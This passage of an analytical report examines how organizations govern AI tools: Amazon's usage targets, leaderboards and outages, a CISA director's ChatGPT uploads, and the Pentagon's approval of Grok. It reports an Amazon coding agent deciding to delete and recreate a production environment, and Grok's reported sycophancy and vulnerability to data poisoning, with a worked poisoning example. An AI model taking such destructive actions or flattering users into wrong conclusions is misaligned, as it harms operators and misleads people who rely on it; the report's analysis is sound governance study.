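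Starting from zero, the company that loses 5 percent of its items a month has about 8,000 after one year, 22,000 after two and 48,000 after three. The company that loses 15 percent has about 4,600, 7,100 and 8,400, and its total approaches but never passes 10,000. That limit, ten items per employee, is still ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT in the same illustration, so faster removal prevents runaway growth but does not bring the total back to that level.

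All of these numbers are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis do not claim that any organization has crossed the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ. The other steps of their argument have better evidence. Building a small tool has become cheap, and in a McKinsey survey they cite, nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. Agents also act more. In just over a year, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyze, rose from 27 to 65 percent of Model Context Protocol tool use. None of this shows that the resulting tools reproduce. Adding ClawPod to OpenClaw takes one command, after which a second outside company handles the agent's web traffic, but the model counts this toward ρ and not σ because a person still has to decide to add it and open an account with Massive.

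Abandonment may keep many organizations well below the threshold for exponential growth, because people use a lot of scripts once and forget them. If half of all items fell out of use every month and a fifth of all items were agents, each agent would have to create more than two and a half new items a month to cross that threshold. But a forgotten script may still run every Monday for years with the password of someone who has left the company.

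The model also assumes, optimistically, that the organization removes a fixed share of the items, so a team that deletes 150 out of 1,000 would delete 1,500 out of 10,000. A real team has a limited staff and can handle only a limited number of cases. Once the items multiply faster than the team can work, it falls further behind every month. But growth has limits too, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, because a company will eventually run out of useful tasks to automate or money to pay for the AI models.

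If the model is roughly right, company bans affect the less important quantity. A ban on OpenClaw lowers *A*, the number of users, and so does an approved agent that people like better. Halving the number of users halves the total at any given time, but above the threshold the total keeps growing at the same rate. In the example with 5 percent removal, halving the number of users would delay the company's reaching any given total by at most about 14 months. Requiring agents to get permission to schedule a program or connect to a new service lowers σ instead, and the total may then level off even if everybody uses agents. Such limits also use up less of employees' compliance budget than a ban, since people can keep the agent and need permission only for some of what it does.

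An organization could measure σ to find out whether it should worry. It would choose a few dozen computers whose users consented, record every new script and scheduled task for three months, and note whether a person or a program created each one. Scripts that an agent wrote at its user's request would count toward ρ, and only those that no one asked for would count toward σ. If there were hardly any unrequested scripts, the organization could treat unapproved agents as a larger version of a familiar problem.

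## Amazon's targets for AI use and its missing safeguards

At Amazon, the pressure to use AI came from leadership, which set a target for more than 80 percent of developers to use AI tools every week. In March 2026, an internal briefing note listed generative AI among the factors behind recent failures and stated that "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" for it. Few of the developers were breaking a rule, because Amazon had urged them to use the tools before it had settled all the rules.

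Much of the story comes from leaked documents and unnamed employees, as reported mainly by the Financial Times, Reuters, CNBC and Business Insider. Amazon has published two replies, which contradict the reports on some points and do not dispute others.

### One recommended tool

Amazon released Kiro, its own AI coding agent, in July 2025. In a November memo, two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told engineers that Kiro was now the recommended tool and that Amazon did not plan to support additional AI coding tools from other companies. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, Amazon had changed its guidance on OpenAI's Codex to "Do Not Use" in October, after assessing it for about six months. It had also briefly given Claude Code that label, but removed the label after a reporter asked about it.

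The passages Reuters quoted are about using engineers' feedback to improve Amazon's own products, not about security. Kiro also runs largely on Anthropic's models, so Amazon can't have steered people away from Claude Code because it distrusted the models behind it. The assessment of Codex may have found real problems, but an engineer who sees a "Do Not Use" label disappear after a press inquiry has some reason to doubt the next label.

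TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* describes engineers' objections to a rule requiring teams to get formal approval before using outside AI tools on code for live products. In February 2026, about 1,500 employees had backed adopting Claude Code in an internal forum thread, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. Some of them had to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and found it awkward that they could not use it themselves.

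Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reported that Amazon gave way in early May, making Claude Code available first and Codex a week later, both running on Bedrock. As at Samsung, an in-house tool had not been enough. Amazon said that 83 percent of its engineers were using Kiro, up from the roughly 70 percent it reported in February.

### The December interruption

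In December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* repeats this account and includes Amazon's reply that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". It also describes the 80 percent target as a goal for Kiro, although other accounts apply it to AI tools in general.

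In February 2026, Amazon published a statement titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and stressed that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also told reporters that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

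The two accounts are compatible. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to. Access controls are the main safeguard against an agent's bad decisions causing outages. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But if the four sources are right, an AI tool made the damaging choice, so "coincidence" is a poor description of its involvement.

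Before the incident, Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review what they did, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon then required peer review before anyone could get access to production systems, which customers rely on. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published the number of failures per change with and without AI, which outsiders would need to check this.

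The Financial Times also reported a second incident, and Amazon's replies about it differ slightly. In its published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes another reply, in which Amazon said only that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

### The March briefing note

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. It was one of four severe incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon's retail technology group discussed the failures on March 10 at its weekly meeting, which is normally optional. Treadwell reportedly asked people to attend this one, according to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address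 issues*.

The first of two versions of the briefing note for that meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, when Amazon released Kiro. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The leaked versions don't show whether this was to correct a mistake or to hide an embarrassment. Treadwell also announced "controlled friction", meaning extra steps before engineers could change the most critical parts of the store.

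In a second public statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", yet described an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The bad advice was surely part of the cause. Amazon seems to argue that its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake, whatever prompted it. That is a sound principle for designing systems, but a company that used it to classify the causes of incidents would hardly ever attribute one to AI.

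Amazon's statement also addresses a narrower claim than the one in the deleted passage. It covers outages within about a week, whereas the note described a pattern over several months. A person can also write a "GenAI-assisted change" on an AI tool's advice, so the absence of AI-written code does not rule out such a change.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026) for *'Proceed with caution'*. Business Insider then obtained documents about a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. NDTV reported that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If this applied to every change, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny a new approval rule for engineers who use AI, even though they now faced more review.

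### A leaderboard for using AI

KiroRank, an internal leaderboard, ranked Amazon employees by how many AI tokens they used. Tokens are short pieces of text that AI companies use to set their prices. Some employees climbed the ranking by giving agents pointless tasks, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. They used MeshClaw, an in-house platform whose agents can deploy code and sort email, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. One employee told the Financial Times that there was "just so much pressure to use these tools".

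MeshClaw is a variant of OpenClaw, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Some Amazon staff were running it just to use up tokens while other technology companies were banning OpenClaw. Having an agent repeatedly summarize meaningless text poses little risk, but having it read real email for no purpose exposes the company to prompt injection without any benefit.

Amazon shut down the KiroRank leaderboard on May 29, 2026. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. A spokesperson described the leaderboard as an informal tracker created by a group of employees, but the 80 percent target came from the leadership.

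Amazon also said that usage figures would not count in performance evaluations. Several employees believed their managers were watching the figures anyway, according to esimstudios (2026), a blog that summarized the Financial Times report. A memo that Amazon published on October 27 makes their suspicion look reasonable. The memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), called measures such as token use "deeply flawed". But it also said that engineers could appropriately consider them, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers, according to the passage quoted in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) pointed out that the memo does not say whether managers use the figures in formal reviews or promotions.

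### Why rewarding use can reduce care

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A reward for a measured task increases the effort that goes into it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, it also reduces the effort that goes into everything else. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured one is proportional to

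*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *s* is the number of hours of unmeasured work the employee gives up for each additional hour of measured work. (The full formula also lowers the reward when the measure is noisy, because employees dislike pay that depends on luck.)

In a hypothetical example, an additional hour of AI-assisted coding is worth $60 to the company, an additional hour of checking code is worth $150, and each additional hour of AI-assisted coding displaces half an hour of checking. The net value of that additional hour of coding is 60 − 0.5 × 150 = −$15, so the company should not reward AI use at all. If it does, and an engineer responds with ten more hours of AI-assisted coding a week, the company gains $600 worth of code and loses $750 worth of checking,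 but its dashboard shows only the ten hours. If each additional hour displaced only 12 minutes of checking, the net value would be +$30, and a modest reward would make sense.

Coding agents change these numbers because they produce code quickly and somebody still has to find the errors. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a December 2025 analysis of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. The ratio may not hold for newer models, and CodeRabbit, which did the analysis, sells code reviews. CodeRabbit's David Loker also told Nolan that an increase in throughput is very easy to measure while the consequences are not, which is the situation in the model.

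Tokenmaxxing fits the theory well. KiroRank rewarded token use, and employees responded by running pointless tasks, which had a negative *B*₁ because Amazon had to pay for the computing. There is less evidence that the reward also drew effort away from checking. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people "stop reviewing the code altogether", but blamed their heavy reliance on AI, not the target. People may stop checking because the tool is usually right. Nobody has reported that the engineers behind the December and March failures were trying to raise their usage figures.

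Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which counts AI-assisted code that people actually put to use. This removes the reward for pointless tasks, but an hour of careful checking still adds nothing to the count. Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that those tasks no longer compete with measured ones for the same person's time. Requiring a second reviewer does roughly this, as long as nobody ranks the reviewers on how much code they ship themselves. A measure of speed, such as the Pentagon's for adopting AI, has the same weakness unless someone also measures what people skip to save time.

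### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept a known danger as normal because earlier exposures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets failed on an unusually cold morning and let hot gas escape.

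In the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they concluded from tests that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage. They classified the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights brought more damage, they went through a similar process. Each time, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted and gave less weight to the original design.

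Vaughan concluded from the documents and interviews that engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people assumed that managers had broken them to keep to the launch schedule. They had reported the damage, analyzed it and obtained the formal approvals that NASA's procedures required. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, even that decision followed the accepted procedures, so a stricter check for rule-breaking would have found little.

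Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, there would still have been about a 38 percent chance of 24 successes in a row.

Like NASA, Amazon had a series of warnings. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". An organization that files such incidents under "user error" may learn little about the tool. But NASA's engineers started from a clear standard and moved away from it one step at a time, whereas Amazon had not finished setting its own. Amazon also tightened its rules after the failures, requiring peer review after December and two reviews per change after March, while NASA responded to damaged rings by accepting more damage.

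The public record therefore contains little evidence that Vaughan's explanation applies to Amazon. The company's incident reports, which it calls Corrections of Error, could provide more. If they showed that reviewers had repeatedly treated AI-related mistakes as ordinary ones before the December interruption, Amazon's case would be much more like NASA's.

### Drift toward the safety boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place between three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers move away from financial failure by demanding more output at lower cost, and staff move away from unbearable workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to bring the organization closer to accidents, even if no standard has been broken or weakened.

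People notice cost and effort every day, but they often discover the safety boundary only by crossing it, and backup protections can keep them from noticing even then. If two people are supposed to check each change, either can skip the check without consequences as long as the other does it, so the first sign of trouble comes when both fail to check the same change.

Both kinds of pressure are visible at Amazon. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, while projecting $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. In May 2025, TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* had already described teams that had lost half their developers but still had to deliver the same amount of code. One engineer said website features that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready in a few days. Accepting an agent's code after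 a quick look is an obvious way for engineers in that position to reduce their workload.

Treadwell's "controlled friction" pushes in the opposite direction. Rasmussen would probably have wanted more, since he thought organizations should make the boundary visible and teach people to cope near it, instead of only fighting departures from the rules. The code safety reset was also due to last 90 days, and nothing suggests the pressure on costs and deadlines would end with it. However, The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents in which Amazon said it was working on longer-term safeguards.

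Rasmussen's account fits what we know of Amazon better than Vaughan's, but it also fits almost any company with tight budgets, and most of those don't have four severe outages in a week. Evidence of pressure isn't enough to show drift. That would take several months of figures from Amazon on how long reviewers spent on each change and how many changes nobody reviewed properly. Of the three explanations, the multitask model has the most direct support, because employees described doing what it predicts, but their accounts support it as an explanation for wasted tokens, not for the outages.

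### Did the targets improve results?

Heavy AI use also earned recognition outside Amazon. Fortune (2026) described rewards for the heaviest users as a growing trend among the largest cloud companies. At Meta, employees created a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, heise reported. It tracked token use across 85,000 employees and singled out the top 250, according to the Miami Herald. Meta was also among the companies that had banned OpenClaw, so employees recognized for heavy AI use could still get into trouble for using that tool. The leaderboard ended in April 2026 according to heise, or in late May according to the Miami Herald. Neither outlet mentions any evidence that it had improved Meta's products.

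Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear relationship between higher AI spending and successful products. By April, Uber had used up its annual budget for certain AI coding tools. Toby Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, had earlier called the use of AI "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained about "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more work.

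The main evidence for targets comes from Amazon's October memo, in which Terkowitz wrote that measures such as token use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". According to the memo, the teams that had embraced AI the most were delivering more and those that had not were falling behind, but Amazon gave no figures. The memo also describes long-term outcomes as hard to measure, so the outputs may be counts such as the number of code changes, which AI would increase whether or not the changes were any good.

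Even a real correlation between AI use and output would not show that the target helped. Suppose 60 out of 100 engineers use AI because it suits their work, and they produce 20 percent more as a result. A target then persuades another 20 to use it on work where it makes no difference. The 80 users now produce 15 percent more on average than the 20 who still don't use it, even though the target has added nothing. The best argument for a target is that some of the engineers it persuades might discover that the tool helps them. They need to discover this only once, so the argument favors a temporary target.

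In the October memo, Terkowitz wrote that if AI does not help engineers with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and they should document why and tell their manager. But Terkowitz also advised managers to look at the lowest tenth of AI users and find out why they are not using it effectively, and an engineer can avoid that conversation by running the tool even if it does not help.

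## The head of a cybersecurity agency and the exception for ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Homeland Security blocked ChatGPT for most employees of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had an exception, which he had requested soon after arriving in May, according to Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version*. He then reportedly uploaded CISA contracting documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive material not meant for the public. None of the documents were classified.

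Politico published the story on January 27, 2026, citing four DHS officials who stayed anonymous for fear of retribution. In the statements that reporters quoted, CISA confirmed the permission but neither confirmed nor denied the uploads.

In 2023, DHS began letting employees use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with publicly available information. Boyce (2024) described this policy in *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* and announced an in-house chatbot called DHSChat. By June 2025, a new DHS policy had ended permission to use the commercial chatbots. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) told members of the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and cancel any subscriptions. They could use DHSChat instead, including for material marked "for official use only".

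DHS therefore had an approved tool for documents like the ones Gottumukkala reportedly uploaded. Nobody has reported whether he had access to it, but as head of a DHS agency, he could presumably have gotten access by asking.

### The agency's account

CISA's director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk, noted that CISA's dates differ from Politico's. The agency said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Politico's sources said that security sensors detected the uploads in August and raised several alerts in the first week alone.

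Both accounts can be true only if the alerts came two weeks or more after the uploads, perhaps because someone scanned old records, though automated warnings normally arrive much faster. The dates matter because the exception was temporary. If it ended in July, any use in August was a violation, but CISA has not said when it ended.

The phrase "DHS controls" is also vague. If it means that DHS monitored what left its network, the alerts show that the monitoring worked. But an alert after an upload does not retrieve the document, and DHS's controls do not govern what OpenAI does with its copy.

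Gottumukkala made the request to the office of CISA's chief information officer, which works for the head of the agency. One anonymous official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the permission. Whether or not that is true, any chief information officer would find it hard to refuse the boss, so the approval is weak evidence that someone had weighed the risk. Gottumukkala later clashed with the chief information officer, Robert Costello, and tried to remove him, but the reports do not connect the clash to ChatGPT.

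### What was a breach and what was not

Using ChatGPT was not a breach while the exception lasted. Unlike in the Pentagon's case with the chatbot Grok, there is also no report that Gottumukkala overrode a negative finding by CISA's reviewers.

However, permission to use a tool may not cover every document. Under the 2023 policy, DHS employees could use ChatGPT but could enter only public information. The uploads were within the rules only if the exception allowed documents marked "for official use only", and CISA has not published the exception's terms.

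Without such an allowance, the uploads probably broke the rules on handling documents. DHS's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), a directive the department has since revised, lets employees share this material only with people who need it for authorized government work. They may not send it to personal email accounts or post it on public websites, and any computer system that stores it must be certified to federal and DHS standards. A consumer chatbot account does not meet these conditions. The directive also makes the heads of DHS agencies responsible for compliance with the standards, which at CISA would have been Gottumukkala's duty.

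The label alone does not prove that disclosing the documents was dangerous. Under the same directive, any employee can apply it to many categories of information, and staff may send labeled documents by ordinary email when encryption is impractical. A contracting document could reveal how the agency protects its systems or contain little that an attacker would want.

DHS reviewed the incident, and its acting general counsel and chief information officer helped assess the possible harm, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). Gottumukkala also met with Costello and CISA's chief counsel to discuss how to handle such material properly. DHS policy calls for an inquiry whenever someone exposes material of this kind, partly to decide whether discipline is appropriate, so the review alone does not establish a violation. The department has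 not published its conclusions.

### Grassley's questions and the outcome

Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala a letter with eight questions on February 5, 2026 (Grassley, 2026). He asked why Gottumukkala had wanted the public version of ChatGPT, what guidance Gottumukkala had received, and what "short-term and limited" had meant on paper and in practice. The answers to these three questions would largely settle whether the uploads were a breach. Grassley also requested copies of the documents and of the unredacted review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

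The deadline was February 19, and neither side appears to have published a reply. Grassley (2026) still referred to the ChatGPT matter as "allegations" in a June 11 letter to CISA about a contractor who had reportedly left agency passwords on a public website.

By then Gottumukkala had left the agency. DHS moved him to its headquarters on February 26 as director of strategic implementation, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and an official praised his "remarkable job in a thankless task". Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) also reported the reassignment. Costello had lost his post a few hours earlier that day. DHS did not link Gottumukkala's move to ChatGPT, and he had been involved in other controversies, including a polygraph test he reportedly failed, though he disputed that description. The reassignment should therefore not be treated as a penalty for the uploads.

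It is hard to say whether a junior employee would have fared worse. Government Executive's *Some DHS agencies are more likely to discipline employees than supervisors* (2024) covers a study of four DHS agencies by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. Supervisors there were less likely to be disciplined than other staff, but the agencies' records were too incomplete to explain why. Supervisors may have been treated more leniently or broken fewer rules.

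### Do senior people take more risks with AI?

Several surveys suggest that unapproved AI is most popular among senior leaders. In a survey for the security vendor BlackFog (2026), 69 percent of presidents and other top executives believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, as did 66 percent of directors and senior vice presidents. Only 38 percent of junior executives and 37 percent of administrative staff agreed, according to BlackFog's summary.

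The Cybernews survey measured behavior, whereas that question was about opinions. It found that 93 percent of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools, compared with 73 percent of managers and 62 percent of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reported that 65 percent of decision-makers used such tools in a survey by the technology firm TrustedTech, compared with 31 percent of the employees below them.

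Senior people may have more uses for AI because they spend much of their day reading and writing documents, tasks chatbots do well. Suppose 90 percent of decision-makers and 45 percent of other staff use AI at work, and two-thirds of the users in each group use an unapproved tool. Then 60 percent of the decision-makers and 30 percent of the others use one. These invented numbers are close to TrustedTech's result, even though the users in both groups are equally careless. A survey could rule this out only by comparing senior and junior people who use AI equally often.

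Differences in authority also complicate the comparison. A chief executive who decides to use a chatbot has arguably approved it, while a trainee has not. Making decisions about speed and risk is also part of an executive's job, so executives' answers to BlackFog may partly reflect that. But their authority does not make the decision a good one if they have not consulted the security team, and they often handle the company's most sensitive files, such as merger plans and salaries.

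Accounts of research by UpGuard, another security company, differ on which employees use unapproved AI most. According to TechCentral.ie, middle managers and low-level employees were the most likely to use it at all, while executives were the most likely to use it regularly. TechIntelPro's *UpGuard report 80% of employees use unapproved AI tools* instead reports that use rises with seniority, and that 69 percent of chief information security officers used unapproved AI. These officers usually help write the rules, so this may be hypocrisy, but some may have been testing tools before deciding whether to allow them.

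The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that mainly junior staff use unapproved AI, but it does not show that seniority itself makes people reckless.

### What managers know

In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct managers knew and approved, and another 16 percent said their managers did not care, according to *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces*. Since 59 percent of all employees surveyed used such tools, about a third of the sample reported doing so with a manager's approval. That share may be too high, because people who want to justify a habit may take a manager's silence for approval.

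Most of these managers were probably not letting anyone break a clear ban. Only 10 percent of all respondents said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI, according to the Journal of Accountancy, while 23 percent said it had no policy and 16 percent said it actively encouraged such use. Even if everyone under a strict ban had ignored it, they would make up only about one in six users of unapproved AI. Some of the other users may have broken milder rules, but many had a manager's permission and no written rule against what they did.

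In a BlackFog survey, 21 percent of respondents believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved AI as long as the work was done on time, IT Brief reported.

### A no-smoking rule that nobody followed

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner described an extreme case of such tolerance in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), his study of an American gypsum plant. The plant had a no-smoking rule, which its insurance company had demanded, but workers smoked anyway and managers did not stop them. When an inspector was due, word went around and people put out their cigarettes until the inspector had left.

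Gouldner called this "mock bureaucracy", meaning that neither managers nor workers treat a rule as binding. It caused little conflict because both sides regarded the rule as an outsider's idea, and breaking it together even improved relations between them. But both sides supported many of the plant's safety rules and took them seriously, and management punished workers for breaking a rule against absence, which the workers resented. How people treated a rule depended largely on who had wanted it and whether they thought it made sense.

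An AI policy can become a mock rule if the company wrote it mainly to satisfy an insurer, a regulator or a large customer. The company can show the policy to an auditor while a manager thanks an employee for a report that both know came from a personal ChatGPT account. Comparing the use of unapproved tools during an audit with use a month later is one way to test for this. If use drops during the audit and then recovers, people are following the policy only while the auditor is there, much as the gypsum workers did with the inspector.

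CISA enforced its restriction on ChatGPT for most staff. It blocked the tool by default and required permission for an exception, and its sensors raised alerts even when the user was the acting director.

Employers who tolerate a mock rule for years may also find it hard to enforce later. Workers at Gouldner's plant liked their managers' leniency and resented a new manager who tightened discipline. Employees whose boss has praised their AI-written reports will likewise feel cheated if the company suddenly disciplines them for using the tool.

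### How staff work out the real rule

Few employees learn a policy by reading it closely. They watch what their manager does and what happens to people who get caught. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the company means its ban on chatbots. The employee also guesses that one manager in ten would openly use a chatbot if the company meant the ban, and six in ten if it did not. After seeing one manager use it, the employee should put the chance that the ban is real at

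(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%

A second manager, acting independently of the first, would reduce it to about 3 percent. The written rule has not changed, but the employee now has good reason to think it does not count.

An exception can have the same effect if staff see the manager using the tool but do not know that it is permitted. If they know, and think the company would grant such exceptions whether or not it meant the ban, they learn nothing from the manager's behavior and their estimate stays at 50 percent. Companies therefore have a reason to tell staff who holds an exception, for which data and until when. Telling them will not prevent all the damage, because some people will conclude that the tool can't be very dangerous if the boss may use it, and others will resent the privilege.

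They will have less reason for either if anyone with the same need can get an exception on the same terms. Requests should also be decided by someone who does not work for the person making them. The chief information officer of DHS, who does not report to the head of CISA, could decide on such requests.

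## The Pentagon's approval of Grok after its own reviewers' warnings

In February 2026, the Pentagon agreed to let the military use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on its classified networks. Government reviewers had reportedly been warning about Grok since 2024. The decision was broader than the exception at CISA, which covered the acting director and some other employees, because it opened a whole department's networks. About six weeks before the decision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had instructed the department, in a new strategy, on how to weigh such warnings.

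### How Grok reached the classified networks

xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million on July 14, 2025. The Pentagon's AI office made awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Less than a week before, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". A former defense employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the group of four, a report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later cited in a letter to Hegseth.

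The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, had planned its own deal with xAI but dropped it after the antisemitic posts. Its leaders then told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's purchasing list, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of WIRED's reporting. In September 2025, GSA agreed to offer Grok to any federal agency for 42 cents until March 2027.

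Hegseth announced on January 12, 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon network. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) noted that this came days after people had used Grok to make sexualized fake images of others without their consent. On February 23, an unnamed Defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on those systems. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms. The Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off at the time, so it had good reason to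 want a replacement soon, and xAI had already signed an agreement.

### What the reviewers reportedly found

Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from a Wall Street Journal article published on February 27, which relied heavily on unnamed officials. Warren quoted it in her letter. Wilkins retold it for the technology site Futurism in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, and Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings* gives much the same findings. These accounts agree mainly because they share a source. The one assessment in Grok's favor also comes from an unnamed official, whom Miranda Nazzaro quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

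| Reviewer | Reported finding | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), classified review, 2024 | Grok had security concerns that other models did not, and was a higher risk than Claude | Unnamed officials, in Warren and Particle.news |
| GSA's AI safety team and data office, by September 2025 | Agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines | One unnamed GSA official, in FedScoop |
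| GSA, later assessment | Grok was too eager to please and too easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling | Unnamed officials, in Wilkins and Particle.news |
| The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI | Internal memos about Grok's safety problems | Unnamed officials, in Warren |

People who had tested Grok for the government also thought it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or slanted material corrupts a model's training data. An attacker might publish a few hundred fake articles about a foreign port, and a developer that collects text from the internet might include them in the next round of training. An analyst who later asked about the port would get the attacker's version. Moving the model to a network with no internet connection would not help, because the model would already have learned from the fake articles.

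A model that agrees too readily with its users can mislead them even without an attacker. An analyst who suspects that a convoy is carrying missiles may ask a leading question and get a confident but wrong yes. If a second analyst asks the same model the same way, the repeated error can look like independent confirmation.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its review was the Pentagon's own. The department's responsible AI chief was even closer to the decision. According to the biography in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the chief headed the division that issued the department's generative AI policy and led its red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) of the most advanced models. The chief reportedly stepped down partly because safety and governance had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI. DefenseScoop reported that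 the Pentagon's AI office also lost senior leaders and technical staff during 2025, which left fewer experienced people to do such reviews.

These findings are still weaker evidence than a clear rejection would be. The NSA reportedly ranked Grok below other models, but a model can be less secure than Claude and still be secure enough to sort supply orders. The NSA's review also predates Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The antisemitic posts followed a change to Grok's standing instructions, which xAI then reversed. Because one line of text can cause such a fault, it is easy to fix but also easy to reintroduce.

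GSA's two assessments are hard to reconcile. GSA evaluates models for particular tasks, so its staff may have found Grok 4 acceptable for some uses and unsafe for others. The White House had asked for Grok's return before the favorable assessment, and that request may have influenced the result, but nobody has shown that it did.

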